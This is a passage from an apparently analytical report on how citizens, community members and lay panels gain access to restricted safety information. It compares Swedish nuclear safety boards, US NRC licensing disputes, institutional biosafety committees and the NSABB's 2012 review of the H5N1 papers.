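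A single question was enough to get that answer, though nothing in the exchange suggests that the operator changed anything as a result. At Forsmark, a member brought the board a more local problem in October 2025, one that an engineer at the reactor might never have thought of. Nearly 200 properties in one part of the outer emergency zone had trouble getting reliable mobile coverage indoors, and many tourists and birdwatchers visited the area in summer. The member asked how to get a phone mast built there. Lokala säkerhetsnämnden's *Sammanträdesprotokoll* (2025) records that a county official agreed to take the question away.

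Verneholt judged that operators were meeting their duty to inform the boards and that the arrangement worked well in practice. The boards' hardest task was informing the public, and they struggled to attract interest in their public meetings.

The boards also left money unspent. They may commission their own investigations if they can afford them, and each can receive up to 400,000 kronor a year. By the end of 2021, four of them had accumulated about 4.1 million kronor, or roughly two and a half years of funding. These balances existed before the pandemic, which added to them. Lack of money was probably not the main thing stopping these boards from hiring an independent technical adviser.

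MKG, a Swedish environmental group that scrutinizes nuclear waste, offered another explanation. It argued that local politicians usually lack the expertise to make informed judgments and may feel some solidarity with a plant in their own municipality. An official inquiry in 2011 had also favored opening the boards to other kinds of members. Verneholt preferred to keep elected politicians because they represent the public and have several ways to pass information on.

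Both arguments have some force. Voters can remove a municipal politician who ignores their concerns, but not a volunteer from an environmental group. However, a politician whose town depends on the plant for jobs has a reason not to ask the most awkward questions, and a board made up only of politicians has no member whose main interest is asking them. Adding a few seats for critics would not require removing the elected members.

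The boards may be reorganized. In *En form för kollektivt beslutsfattande* (2024), Statskontoret, the Swedish agency that studies public administration, proposed examining other ways to organize them, for example as part of a larger authority.

### Protected information in American licensing cases

An American group can seek information about how a nuclear plant is protected by joining a licensing case. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests a license may affect have the right to request a hearing before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They have to show how the license could affect them and raise at least one specific objection that the NRC agrees to hear.

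Some of the evidence may be *safeguards information*, which is unclassified but includes details of security measures that could help an attacker. A group can ask for access under a *protective order*, which limits who may read the material and what they may do with it. The group usually nominates its lawyer and an expert. Both must pass a background check and show a need to know, and they must hold a clearance if any of the material is classified. They promise not to disclose the material and can use it only in the case, in sealed filings and closed sessions. The group's other members can't read it, so they must rely on the lawyer and expert, much as the neighbors of Los Alamos relied on their monitors.

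Officials often disagree about who needs to know restricted information. In a 2004 case about a security submission by the power company Duke, a licensing board gave a citizens' group's lawyer and expert access to a closed meeting between Duke and the NRC's staff. The meeting was canceled by the staff, which had already asked the commissioners to review an earlier board order on access to documents. The commissioners had temporarily put that order on hold, according to the NRC.

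#### The Mothers for Peace

The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group in California, objected to a plan to store used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that this refusal was unreasonable and sent the case back to the NRC.

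NRC staff then wrote a new assessment. They estimated that even the most severe attacks they considered plausible would probably give the nearest resident a dose well below 5 rem (about 17 years' worth of natural background radiation). They therefore found no significant effect on the environment. But the result depended on secret attack scenarios and secret figures for how much radioactive material would be released.

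Because the estimated doses were so small, the group suspected that the staff had left out a worse attack, in which someone sets fire to the fuel and its zirconium cladding and contaminates a wide area. It asked for the security studies behind the assessment and offered to examine them in a closed hearing.

The NRC refused, arguing that a meaningful hearing would require it to disclose too much about threats and security arrangements, and that the risk outweighed the benefit "even under protective order". In February 2011, more than three and a half years after the group asked for a hearing, the same court upheld the refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Ninth Circuit, 2011).

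The court found that environmental law does not require hearings and lets agencies withhold whatever the Freedom of Information Act exempts. The Atomic Energy Act does provide for hearings but leaves their form to the NRC. Nothing required the NRC to hold a closed hearing, so the court considered only whether the agency had used its discretion reasonably. The court acknowledged that the group's lawyer and expert might already have suitable clearances, but this did not change the outcome.

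The weakest step in the court's reasoning was to treat the group much like the general public. The court relied on a 1981 Supreme Court ruling that the Navy did not have to publish an environmental study that would reveal whether it stored nuclear weapons in Hawaii. Publicly revealing where weapons are stored is much riskier than showing a file to a cleared lawyer and a cleared expert. The NRC could still have had a good reason to refuse, but it never had to show that these two people were a risk.

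The group's first victory forced the NRC to assess attacks. In the later proceedings, the NRC ordered its staff to list the documents they had used and the legal grounds for withholding them. The NRC also considered land contamination and nonfatal illness, then rejected the group's argument, partly because the group had offered little evidence. NRC staff assured the commissioners that they knew about zirconium fire scenarios and that these did not change their conclusion, but the group had no way to test that assurance.

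The Mothers for Peace also chose not to dispute the legal grounds for withholding the documents, so the court assumed those grounds were valid. American judges can read a withheld document privately to decide whether an agency may keep it secret. Disputing the grounds could have won the release of individual passages, though judges usually defer to agencies on security.

### Who may ask and who settles a refusal

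| | France | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Anyone, and the local commission | The local safety board | A party to a licensing case |
| What officials or operators may refuse | Defense, security and business secrets | Protected security details and unsafe visits | Classified or safeguards information, even to people with clearances |
| Who settles a refusal | An independent commission gives an opinion, then a court can rule | Probably the regulator, because the board cannot compel the operator | The licensing board, the commissioners and then a federal court |
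| Whether the answer can be published | Yes | Yes, except for protected details | Not if it is under a protective order |

Only the American procedure offers citizens a way to access secret information, through a lawyer and an expert, but it is also the procedure under which an agency can most easily refuse. The radiation compensation board's statutory right to records is firmer. In France and Sweden, the right to request information doesn't cover secrets, so people can usually share the answers they get.

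A right to request information is more useful when someone has a reason to keep using it. The Swedish boards can question the operator in person about four times a year. A French resident can write to an operator at any time, but may need the local commission's help to know what to ask for.

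## Community members on laboratory biosafety committees

Community members of an American institutional biosafety committee vote on whether an experiment may go ahead, so they receive information as part of the job, whereas a Swedish safety board has to ask a nuclear operator for it. The committees review their own institution's work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that scientists have recombined or built), and often other biological hazards. The case for giving residents a part in such decisions draws heavily on the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a panel of residents examined recombinant DNA research in 1976.

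### The Cambridge review

In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed a way to insert foreign DNA into bacteria. Some of the scientists involved worried about what might escape, such as a microbe engineered to resist antibiotics. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued safety guidelines that graded laboratories by security from P1 to P4, the highest level. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and its own scientists "disagreed violently" about the danger, according to *One city's concern*, a press account from February 1977.

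The city council held two public hearings. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) recounts that at one of them, councilman David Clem objected that a single agency would fund, encourage and regulate the same research. The council then voted 5–4 for a review board and a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

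The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter to the council how he chose the board's members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the people who disagreed and he thought it would be very hard to find any who had not already made up their minds. Instead he approached residents from different walks of life, including a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. None did scientific research, though one was a specialist in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner chaired the group.

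The board could request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and plans for any P3 laboratory. With the city manager's approval, it could also hire consultants. Members spent about 100 hours over several months hearing evidence and discussing it. They questioned scientists on both sides, and at one long session had them argue the case as lawyers would before a jury. This helped members with the technical material, because opposing scientists could point out flaws in each other's arguments that members had missed.

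The board recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions, The Harvard Crimson reported. Researchers would have to use specially weakened host bacteria, test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in laboratory workers' intestines. The council adopted the recommendations in February 1977, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The city's rules also went beyond the federal ones by requiring safety training and putting laboratory technicians on the universities' committees, according to the National Library of Medicine.

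Scientists who had watched this board did not share the usual worry about lay members' competence. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said that the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. Wald's praise is better evidence because the board had decided against him.

The Cambridge panel took its extra conditions from other groups' reports on the research, according to The Harvard Crimson. Its members chose sensibly among safeguards that experts had already proposed, which is probably what most people would want from a lay panel. They also had unusual advantages. They had months to consider one question, and almost all the evidence was public, so nobody had to rely on a scientist's account of a secret file. The case is strong evidence that residents can follow a technical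 dispute, but much weaker evidence that a volunteer can assess several long applications received shortly before a monthly meeting.

In December 1977, three of the members advised Cambridge's new biohazards committee on how to monitor the research (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). The city now offers free training to residents who are about to join a laboratory's committee.

### Public members in the federal system

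NIH formed a national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974. Its 1976 guidelines required institutions with NIH funding to set up local committees, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. At first, almost all the national committee's members were scientists. In 1978 the government enlarged it to 25 members, adding people with backgrounds in subjects such as law, ethics and public policy. One was Sheldon Krimsky, a planning professor who had served on the Cambridge board. The committee debated new kinds of experiments in public, including the first gene therapy trials, until 2019, when NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials and gave it a broader remit on emerging technologies.

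Local committees approve most of the work. Each must have at least five members. At least two of them must have no other connection with the institution and must "represent the interest of the surrounding community", according to a draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) that keeps the existing rule. That wording does not require a layperson. It would allow a microbiologist from another university in town but exclude a cafeteria worker employed by the institution.

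Following the guidelines is a condition of NIH funding, and NIH can withdraw its money from an institution that ignores them. But an official told Undark that NIH doesn't audit the committees, because it doesn't see that as a funder's role.

### One experiment, from application to minutes

A draft template for committee minutes that NIH (2026) published in August gives the example of a researcher who wants to inject mice with a virus carrying the gene for part of the tetanus toxin. The virus can't copy itself, and the gene works only in cells that make an enzyme called Cre. Human cells don't make Cre, so the gene should stay off if a laboratory worker jabs a finger with the needle.

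The researcher first fills out a registration describing the virus, the gene, the procedures and the proposed containment level. When the geneticist Zach Adelman chaired Virginia Tech's committee, these registrations were 50 to 100 pages long. He assigned each one to members with relevant expertise or, if there were none, to someone at another institution. Community members have a full vote, so they would ordinarily receive the same registration as the other members.

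At the meeting, members with a stake in the project may answer questions but may not help approve it. The others consider what could go wrong and whether the staff have the right training. A community member can ask who will change the mice's bedding the next day, and whether that person will know about the virus, without understanding Cre.

The committee then sets the biosafety level, on a scale from 1 to 4. In one of the template's examples, the committee requires level 2 for the injections and the next 72 hours, with extra care over needles, then level 1. Members can approve the work, approve it with conditions or defer it until the researcher provides more information.

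Secrecy therefore restricts community members mainly in what they may repeat. In October 2025 the chair at UTHealth Houston (2025) reminded members that every protocol was confidential and must not be discussed with anyone outside the committee. Members therefore can't easily ask neighbors beforehand what they think of an experiment.

A laboratory's neighbors can get the minutes of its biosafety committee. Under the draft template, an institution may remove trade secrets, members' home addresses and phone numbers, and details that would directly compromise institutional or national security. It may not remove the names of the members, the lead researchers or the organisms, including the dangerous organisms that the government regulates as "select agents". The committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) read the existing rules similarly and concluded that it could hide a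 project's title only to protect trade or patent secrets, or campus or national security.

Even minutes that follow the rules can be hard to interpret. The minutes of MRIGlobal (2026), a contract research organization, describe a method for detecting "pre-designated members of the microbial gut community" chosen by the sponsor. A resident reading this would have little idea what the laboratory was looking for.

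### What the surveys found

The most detailed figures on outside members are decades old and come from *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), for which GAO surveyed the chairs of all 312 registered committees and received 261 replies. About 70% of those who replied agreed that outside members raised the community's concerns, and a similar share said outside members suggested worthwhile improvements. About three-quarters would have kept outside members even if they had not been required to.

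In GAO's survey of committee chairs, three-quarters did not agree that committees spent too much time explaining technical issues to outside members, and 92% did not see these members as a threat to commercial secrets. But most of the outside members had backgrounds in genetic engineering, so the chairs may have found them easy to work with because they were fellow scientists. The survey also covered only the chairs, who had a reason to speak well of their own committees.

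Committees can review only the work they know about. Some 35% of chairs at public institutions thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing their approval was going on without their knowledge. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a professor at Montana State University, released genetically engineered bacteria into elm trees on campus. He did not ask the university's committee to review the project until more than three weeks later. The committee decided that the NIH guidelines probably did not cover these bacteria, but it had no chance to consider the question before the release.

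#### The Sunshine Project

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, faxed 390 committees to ask for their minutes. Many universities refused. Hammond told Undark that Utah State, a center of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

The survey eventually covered 439 committees at universities, companies and institutes. Hammond's group judged that fewer than 5% gave the public adequate access, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. The group chose the standard itself, and it measured how committees answered a request for records, which is a poor guide to laboratory safety because a careful committee might be bad at answering letters. An institution that can't produce any minutes has a more serious problem, because its committee may not be reviewing anything.

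Committees and NIH officials replied that many universities had misunderstood guidelines that were broad and open to interpretation, according to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). NIH sent two memos to clarify what it expected, one of which was *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004). Misunderstanding may well explain some refusals, but the guidelines were by then 28 years old.

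Margaret Race of the SETI Institute and Hammond published a fuller study in 2008. CISAC's announcement of a Stanford talk that February, *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, describes survey data from hundreds of institutions over four to five years and refers to "serious ongoing problems". Much of this evidence probably came from Hammond's own requests, so it should not count as independent confirmation of his first survey.

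Other researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of those that replied broke NIH's rules by not training their members or by approving research without the full committee. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. These results could be too favorable, because committees that ignore surveys may be worse than those that answer.

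#### More recent evidence

In the fall of 2021, a reporter for Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for their biosafety committees' minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had supplied minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and invitations, and a fifth had its minutes ready after almost five months. The sample is small and limited to one area, but all eight institutions were supposed to provide minutes on request.

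The reporter's visits also produced one of the few public records of what a community member contributes. When a laboratory at Columbia University wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, a community member asked whether its procedures were good enough to keep the two from mixing. This was an excellent question, though the member had expertise in clinical research.

Adelman doubted that any committee involved the public as NIH had intended. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long criticized American biosafety policy, saw a built-in conflict of interest in letting institutions review their own experiments. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, disagreed, arguing that a weak committee could cause an institution more trouble than it was worth. She said weak programs were rare in her experience.

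Some institutions hire a company to run their biosafety committee. By 2022, three companies ran more than 1,000 committees. One, Advarra, kept a network of residents in every major American city who could join a committee at short notice. Another paid its members about $150 a meeting. David Gillum, then the chief safety officer at Arizona State University, doubted that such committees truly represented the community, and said that companies had invited him, a biosafety expert, to serve as a community member. Advarra's Daniel Eisenman replied that members' pay did not depend on their decisions, which answers the suggestion of bribery but not Gillum's doubt about whom the members represent.

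### Putting names and minutes online

Since June 1, 2025, NIH has required much more disclosure about biosafety committees. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), the agency posts the roster of every registered committee, with each member's name and role. Institutions must post minutes of new meetings on their websites as soon as the committee approves them. By December they also had to give NIH the web address for the minutes, according to MRIGlobal's minutes.

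Outsiders can now check who attends committee meetings. At NIH's own committee in Bethesda, Maryland, one of the two unaffiliated members was absent in January (NIH (2026)), and both were among the nine members present in June (NIH (2026)). Nova Southeastern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2025) lists six voting members at a meeting, one of whom was neither a scientist nor affiliated with the university. The public seems to have little interest in attending. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) records that nobody had asked to attend.

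A few meetings can't establish a national attendance rate, but someone could now calculate one from the posted minutes. Influence would be much harder to measure. Under the draft template, institutions need not attribute remarks to individuals, so the minutes may show that the committee asked for better needle training but not that a community member raised it. Institutions could record this without naming anyone by writing "a community member asked."

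#### Staff safety

Biosafety professionals have mostly supported openness in principle, but they worry about the people named in committee records. By 2022 virologists had reported threats and harassment. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Undark that she favored transparency as long as it did not endanger intellectual property, security or researchers' personal safety. When the Chattanooga committee discussed the 2025 rule, someone asked about contact information and was told that the minutes would not include any.

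NIH refuses to let institutions redact names on the grounds that they are generally public already, on university web pages, in scientific papers and in grant databases. This reasoning is fair for a professor who publishes under her own name but weaker for community members, since a retired teacher's name may appear nowhere else in connection with a dangerous virus. However, neighbors can't tell whether an anonymous member represents them. Publishing the name but not the address seems a reasonable compromise, although it could discourage some volunteers.

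#### The 2026 draft

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing its guidelines with a policy that covers more kinds of biological hazard. It took comments until October 19 and does not appear to have issued a final version. The main changes for community members and the public are in the draft and in a comparison by NIH (2026):

| | Rules since June 2025 | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside members | At least two | At least two |
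| Rosters | NIH posts them | Each institution posts its own |
| Minutes | Institution posts them | Institution posts them for at least five years, using a set template |
| Incident reports | Available through the Freedom of Information Act | Institution posts them |
| Lower-risk experiments | No delegated review | One member or a small group may approve some kinds |

Posting incident reports would help residents most, because they could learn about accidents without knowing what to request. Moving the rosters to the institutions' websites would make it harder to compare committees. Delegated review would leave members more time to review dangerous work, but outside members might see a routine experiment only as a line on a list after someone else had approved it, so they would depend on colleagues to recognize which experiments were routine.

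The draft template recommends, but does not require, that at least one unaffiliated member be present for a committee to do business. The Department of Energy's board for classified human research, by contrast, can't vote unless one is present.

Before the draft came out, the biosafety profession's main association had asked NIH to let institutions decide how to appoint community members. ABSA International (2026) argued that limits on how far away members could live, and NIH's view of what counted as a conflict of interest, left too few people who were eligible and willing to serve. Recruitment is difficult, and MRIGlobal was looking for community members who lived closer to one of its sites. But institutions free to choose their own members could also pick outsiders who were unlikely to object. The campaign group Biosafety Now wanted public involvement to be a "cornerstone" of the policy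 and the policy to be written into law, according to a meeting summary by NIH (2026).

### High-containment and classified laboratories

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms can be relatively open. Boston University has a level 4 laboratory, where scientists study viruses such as Ebola. After years of local opposition, the university began posting its biosafety committee's minutes voluntarily, well before NIH required this. The city's public health commission also has an independent committee that must approve all level 3 and level 4 research, and the city council has 30 days to raise concerns about the riskiest projects, though it had never done so as of 2022.

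Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at the university, told Undark that the local rules could slow research and did not necessarily make anyone safer. The health commission's Leon Bethune replied that its inspections provided assurance that federal oversight alone could not. In Texas, by contrast, the only private institution with a level 4 laboratory listed a committee phone number that led to a general menu.

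Federal rules require background checks for employees who work with select agents, but a community member can discuss whether a laboratory's air filters are adequate without entering the room where anthrax is stored. The draft template treats a facility's address as potentially sensitive and the organism's name as public. This distinction is sensible because neighbors need to know what might escape more than they need to know exactly where it is kept.

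Much less is public about classified biological research. The draft's membership rules do not mention security clearances for community members, and institutions may leave details that threaten national security out of the minutes. An institution with a classified project could look for outside members who already have clearances. It could also describe the project to uncleared community members without the secret parts, but they would then vote without full information about the experiment.

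## The US biosecurity board and the 2012 bird flu papers

A laboratory's biosafety committee mainly considers whether an experiment could infect someone by accident. But a published account of some experiments could also help a reader start an outbreak on purpose. Biologists call legitimate research "dual-use" if someone could also use its results or materials to cause serious harm. Since 2004 the US government has had an advisory committee on this problem, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 the board recommended leaving key details out of two papers on bird flu, and in March 2012 it reversed itself.

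### Seats on the board

The board grew out of the work of an expert committee led by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which met between April 2002 and January 2003. The committee looked for ways to reduce the threat of biological attack without holding back research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*.

The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members. The board's 2024 charter, which appears on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, calls for expertise in biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security. It also lists 21 other fields that the secretary may draw on. "Public Perspective" is last on that list, after export controls and "Industry Perspective".

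This is the closest the board comes to a lay seat, but the secretary does not have to fill it, and under the charter, every voting member serves as a subject matter expert. Lawyers and ethicists are also eligible, but they would sit as specialists, not lay members. None of the five voting members that NIH now lists appears to represent the public. They are a university research administrator, a biotechnology company's safety manager, a biomedical engineer, a specialist in preparing hospitals for dangerous infections and a retired immunologist.

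Government officials sit on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) without a vote. In 2012 they came from 15 agencies and departments, according to the board. NIH now lists 11 nonvoting officials, more than twice the number of voting members.

The charter does not require members to hold a security clearance or guarantee them access to classified information. As on other federal advisory committees, a government employee approves every agenda. On this board, that employee works for NIH, which funds much of the research the board discusses and so has an interest in the board's advice.

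### The advice to withhold

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on NIH-funded research into the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*. More than half the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. Each team had produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people in flu research.

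That fall, the government asked the board to review the papers. In December the board advised the authors and journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Members worried that someone could use the data to create and release a very dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The government relayed the advice, but it was not binding.

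The board explained its reasoning in a public statement at the end of January 2012. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full. They had seen new data and clarifications that the board had not, and the US government asked the board to reconsider with the same information. Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that the first recommendation had only been an alert, meant to get a wider group to examine the matter closely.

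### The reversal

The board met in private on March 29 and 30. Members considered both authors' revised papers, the views of flu specialists, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and "relevant security information", according to an official statement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012).

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

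The majority gave two main reasons for recommending publication. The revised papers did not seem to contain anything that would immediately let someone misuse the research, and knowing which changes in the virus to watch for might help health officials spot a dangerous strain in nature. The board also strongly supported the free exchange of research unless the risk was significant and immediate, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought members had come to better understand the work's public health value.

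The health secretary accepted the advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

It is still hard to say whether the majority was right. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reviewed publications from 2019 to 2024 on this kind of research. Two described the ferret findings as significant because they identified changes that could let H5N1 become airborne naturally. Another argued that earlier bird flu experiments had not led directly to any approved vaccine or treatment. None identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from research of this type, though one said that a laboratory accident might have started the COVID-19 pandemic. No attack is known to have been based on the 2012 papers, which is reassuring, but such an attack would be rare even if publication had made it more likely.

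### Who chose the evidence

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's in full. He then wrote a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported. He believed that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", and that members had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes the letter. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, so it is not a neutral source on the dispute, but other news organizations also obtained the letter. 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) reports that he also called the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless".

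Patterson replied that NIH was naturally interested in what the board would recommend, but had no "right answer" in mind and had not tried to steer members toward one. She also thought that Osterholm had misunderstood the meeting's purpose. The board's task was to judge the revised papers and the new data, not to reconsider its advice on the original versions, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

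Patterson's second point has some merit. If the new evidence came mostly from the authors and from flu researchers, a meeting about that evidence would naturally give them much of the time. But the members still had to weigh the benefits of publication against the danger of misuse, so they needed a good account of the danger. If the security briefing was as poor as Osterholm thought, the meeting favored the case for publication, even if nobody intended that.

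A sponsor can influence a board in this way without saying anything false. Suppose an agency invites four researchers who want a paper published and one security analyst who has 20 minutes and cannot discuss the most worrying intelligence. Even if every speaker is honest and the members vote as they think best, the members will probably leave with a clearer idea of the benefits than of the risks, and they can correct for this only if they know what is missing.

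The votes are some evidence against the charge that NIH fixed the outcome. A third of the members opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper after hearing the same speakers as the rest, and Osterholm himself supported publishing Kawaoka's. NIH had also accepted the board's advice to restrict publication in December, when it could have argued against it. These objections weaken Osterholm's claim about what NIH intended more than his narrower complaint that the board heard too little about the risks.

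#### After the dispute

In the summer of 2014 the government announced a new lineup for the board. Eleven of its original members were gone, including Osterholm, according to The Scientist's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity*. Ordinary turnover explains their departure at least as well as punishment does, since the board had first met in 2005 and the original members had served for about nine years.

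The board had also nearly stopped meeting. The Scientist reported that it went more than two years without meeting, but NIH's list of meetings includes one in November 2012, which would make the gap almost 23 months. The same list omits the closed session in March 2012, which was probably the board's most consequential meeting.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders knew the board's first recommendation, the reasons for it, the March votes and the written findings. Once the journals published the papers, any virologist could judge whether they were useful for tracking the disease, and any security specialist could judge whether they were dangerous.

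That was too late to affect the decision. Before the decision, nobody outside a small group could read the original papers, the unpublished disease data or the security information. Outsiders also could not compare the original and revised versions to see whether the danger had changed or the authors had just explained it better.

The public learned about the argument over the agenda only because someone leaked Osterholm's letter. The annual report that the charter requires after a closed meeting does not have to list the speakers. Publishing a list afterward, perhaps without the names of intelligence staff, would let readers see whether the sponsor had invited anyone to argue the other side.

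Osterholm's letter also shows what a member can say about a restricted briefing. He told his colleagues that the briefing was useless, but he didn't publish what was in it. Readers can't check that judgment, but it tells them more than a report that members had taken security into account.

#### What a public member might have added

A member of the public with no knowledge of virology could have asked how NIH chose the speakers, who had declined, and who would argue against publication. The residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge got much of their education by making scientists debate one another, and the biosecurity board could have done the same in a closed room.

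A public member could also have pressed the board on how much extra risk of a deliberate pandemic was worth accepting for earlier warning of a natural one.

This argument has limits. Osterholm could criticize the briefing partly because he knew the field well enough to notice what it left out. A layperson might have found the same briefing impressive, and could not have judged whether the methods would help an attacker. One more vote against Fouchier's paper would also not have changed the outcome, since the result would have been 12 to 7.

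It's also unclear whom the lay member would have represented. A laboratory's neighbors are an identifiable group, but a flu pandemic could reach anyone, and most of the people who had caught H5N1 by then lived in Asia and Egypt. An American layperson would not have represented them well.

### The panel with no published names

A review before funding could prevent a dangerous experiment, but by the time the board saw the bird flu papers, the work was finished and the viruses existed. Its review before publication could only limit who learned about the work.

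In 2014 the government paused funding for some research expected to make flu viruses and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. The board studied the subject for the next two years and in 2016 proposed extra federal oversight for a small group of these experiments. In 2017 the health department set up its own review of proposed research that might create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), an agency in the department, coordinates the review panel.

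The department never told the public who was on the panel. In 2023 GAO recommended that it describe the panel's composition and expertise and explain how reviewers applied their criteria. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not carried out the recommendation, according to GAO.

By July 2025 the panel had received four projects, all from NIH. Researchers changed three or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the panel suggested changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. These results suggest that the panel did not simply approve every project it received.

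Still, four projects in about seven years is very few. NIH told GAO that it supported some 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins covered by the separate dual-use policies. Most of those would not have qualified for the panel, so the two figures cannot be used to calculate a rate of review. But the panel depended on NIH to send it work, and researchers whose proposals might qualify could avoid the review by changing or dropping the part that caused concern. This may have made some experiments safer, but NIH and the researchers often made the important decisions before the panel saw anything.

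Emails obtained by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know give a partial view of an earlier screening stage. The group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an informal committee of NIH scientists that considered a proposal for coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, in 2016. The group argues that the committee assumed things it should have checked. The group is a strong critic of this research, and the episode predates the health department's panel. Still, outsiders learned how the screening worked only because someone demanded the emails.

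#### Reasons for keeping quiet

Officials gave GAO several reasons for limiting what they published. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration said that nothing required them to share the results of their risk reviews. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted any disclosure to consider security risks and proprietary or private information. They and officials at ASPR still supported publishing general information, such as how many projects the agencies had turned down because of risk.

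Protecting security and commercial secrets is a good reason to withhold parts of a proposal, but it does little to justify withholding a reviewer's name. A better argument for anonymity is that reviewers might be harassed, as virologists have been, or lobbied by applicants. The health department could reduce lobbying by naming the members without revealing who reviewed which project.

Because the panel's members are anonymous, readers also can't check them for conflicts of interest or tell whether the panel includes anyone whose career does not depend on this kind of research. If a member had objected as Osterholm did, the public would have had little chance of hearing about it.

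Some members of Congress wanted to replace the arrangement. In March 2025 they introduced bills in the House and Senate that would have created an independent board with power to approve federal funding for high-risk biological research.

### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the dual-use rules with those for enhanced pathogens. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, which gave universities a year to prepare. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already written their procedures.

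The order concerned "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in certain ways and could have serious consequences for society. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said at the signing that the order meant the public could say "no, don't take this risk". That September, the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the administration had missed its own deadlines for a replacement. Meanwhile, NIH suspended funding for the affected projects.

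The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for biological research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern. Research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function work can still get federal funding if it passes a review.

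Microbiologists objected that the definitions were too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said that stopping some of this research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

#### How the new review should work

Suppose a university virologist wants federal money for a project that might make a virus resistant to a vaccine. Under the policy:

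1. The virologist decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. A university official certifies the application.
2. If the project might qualify, the virologist and a review committee at the university write a first analysis of its risks and benefits.
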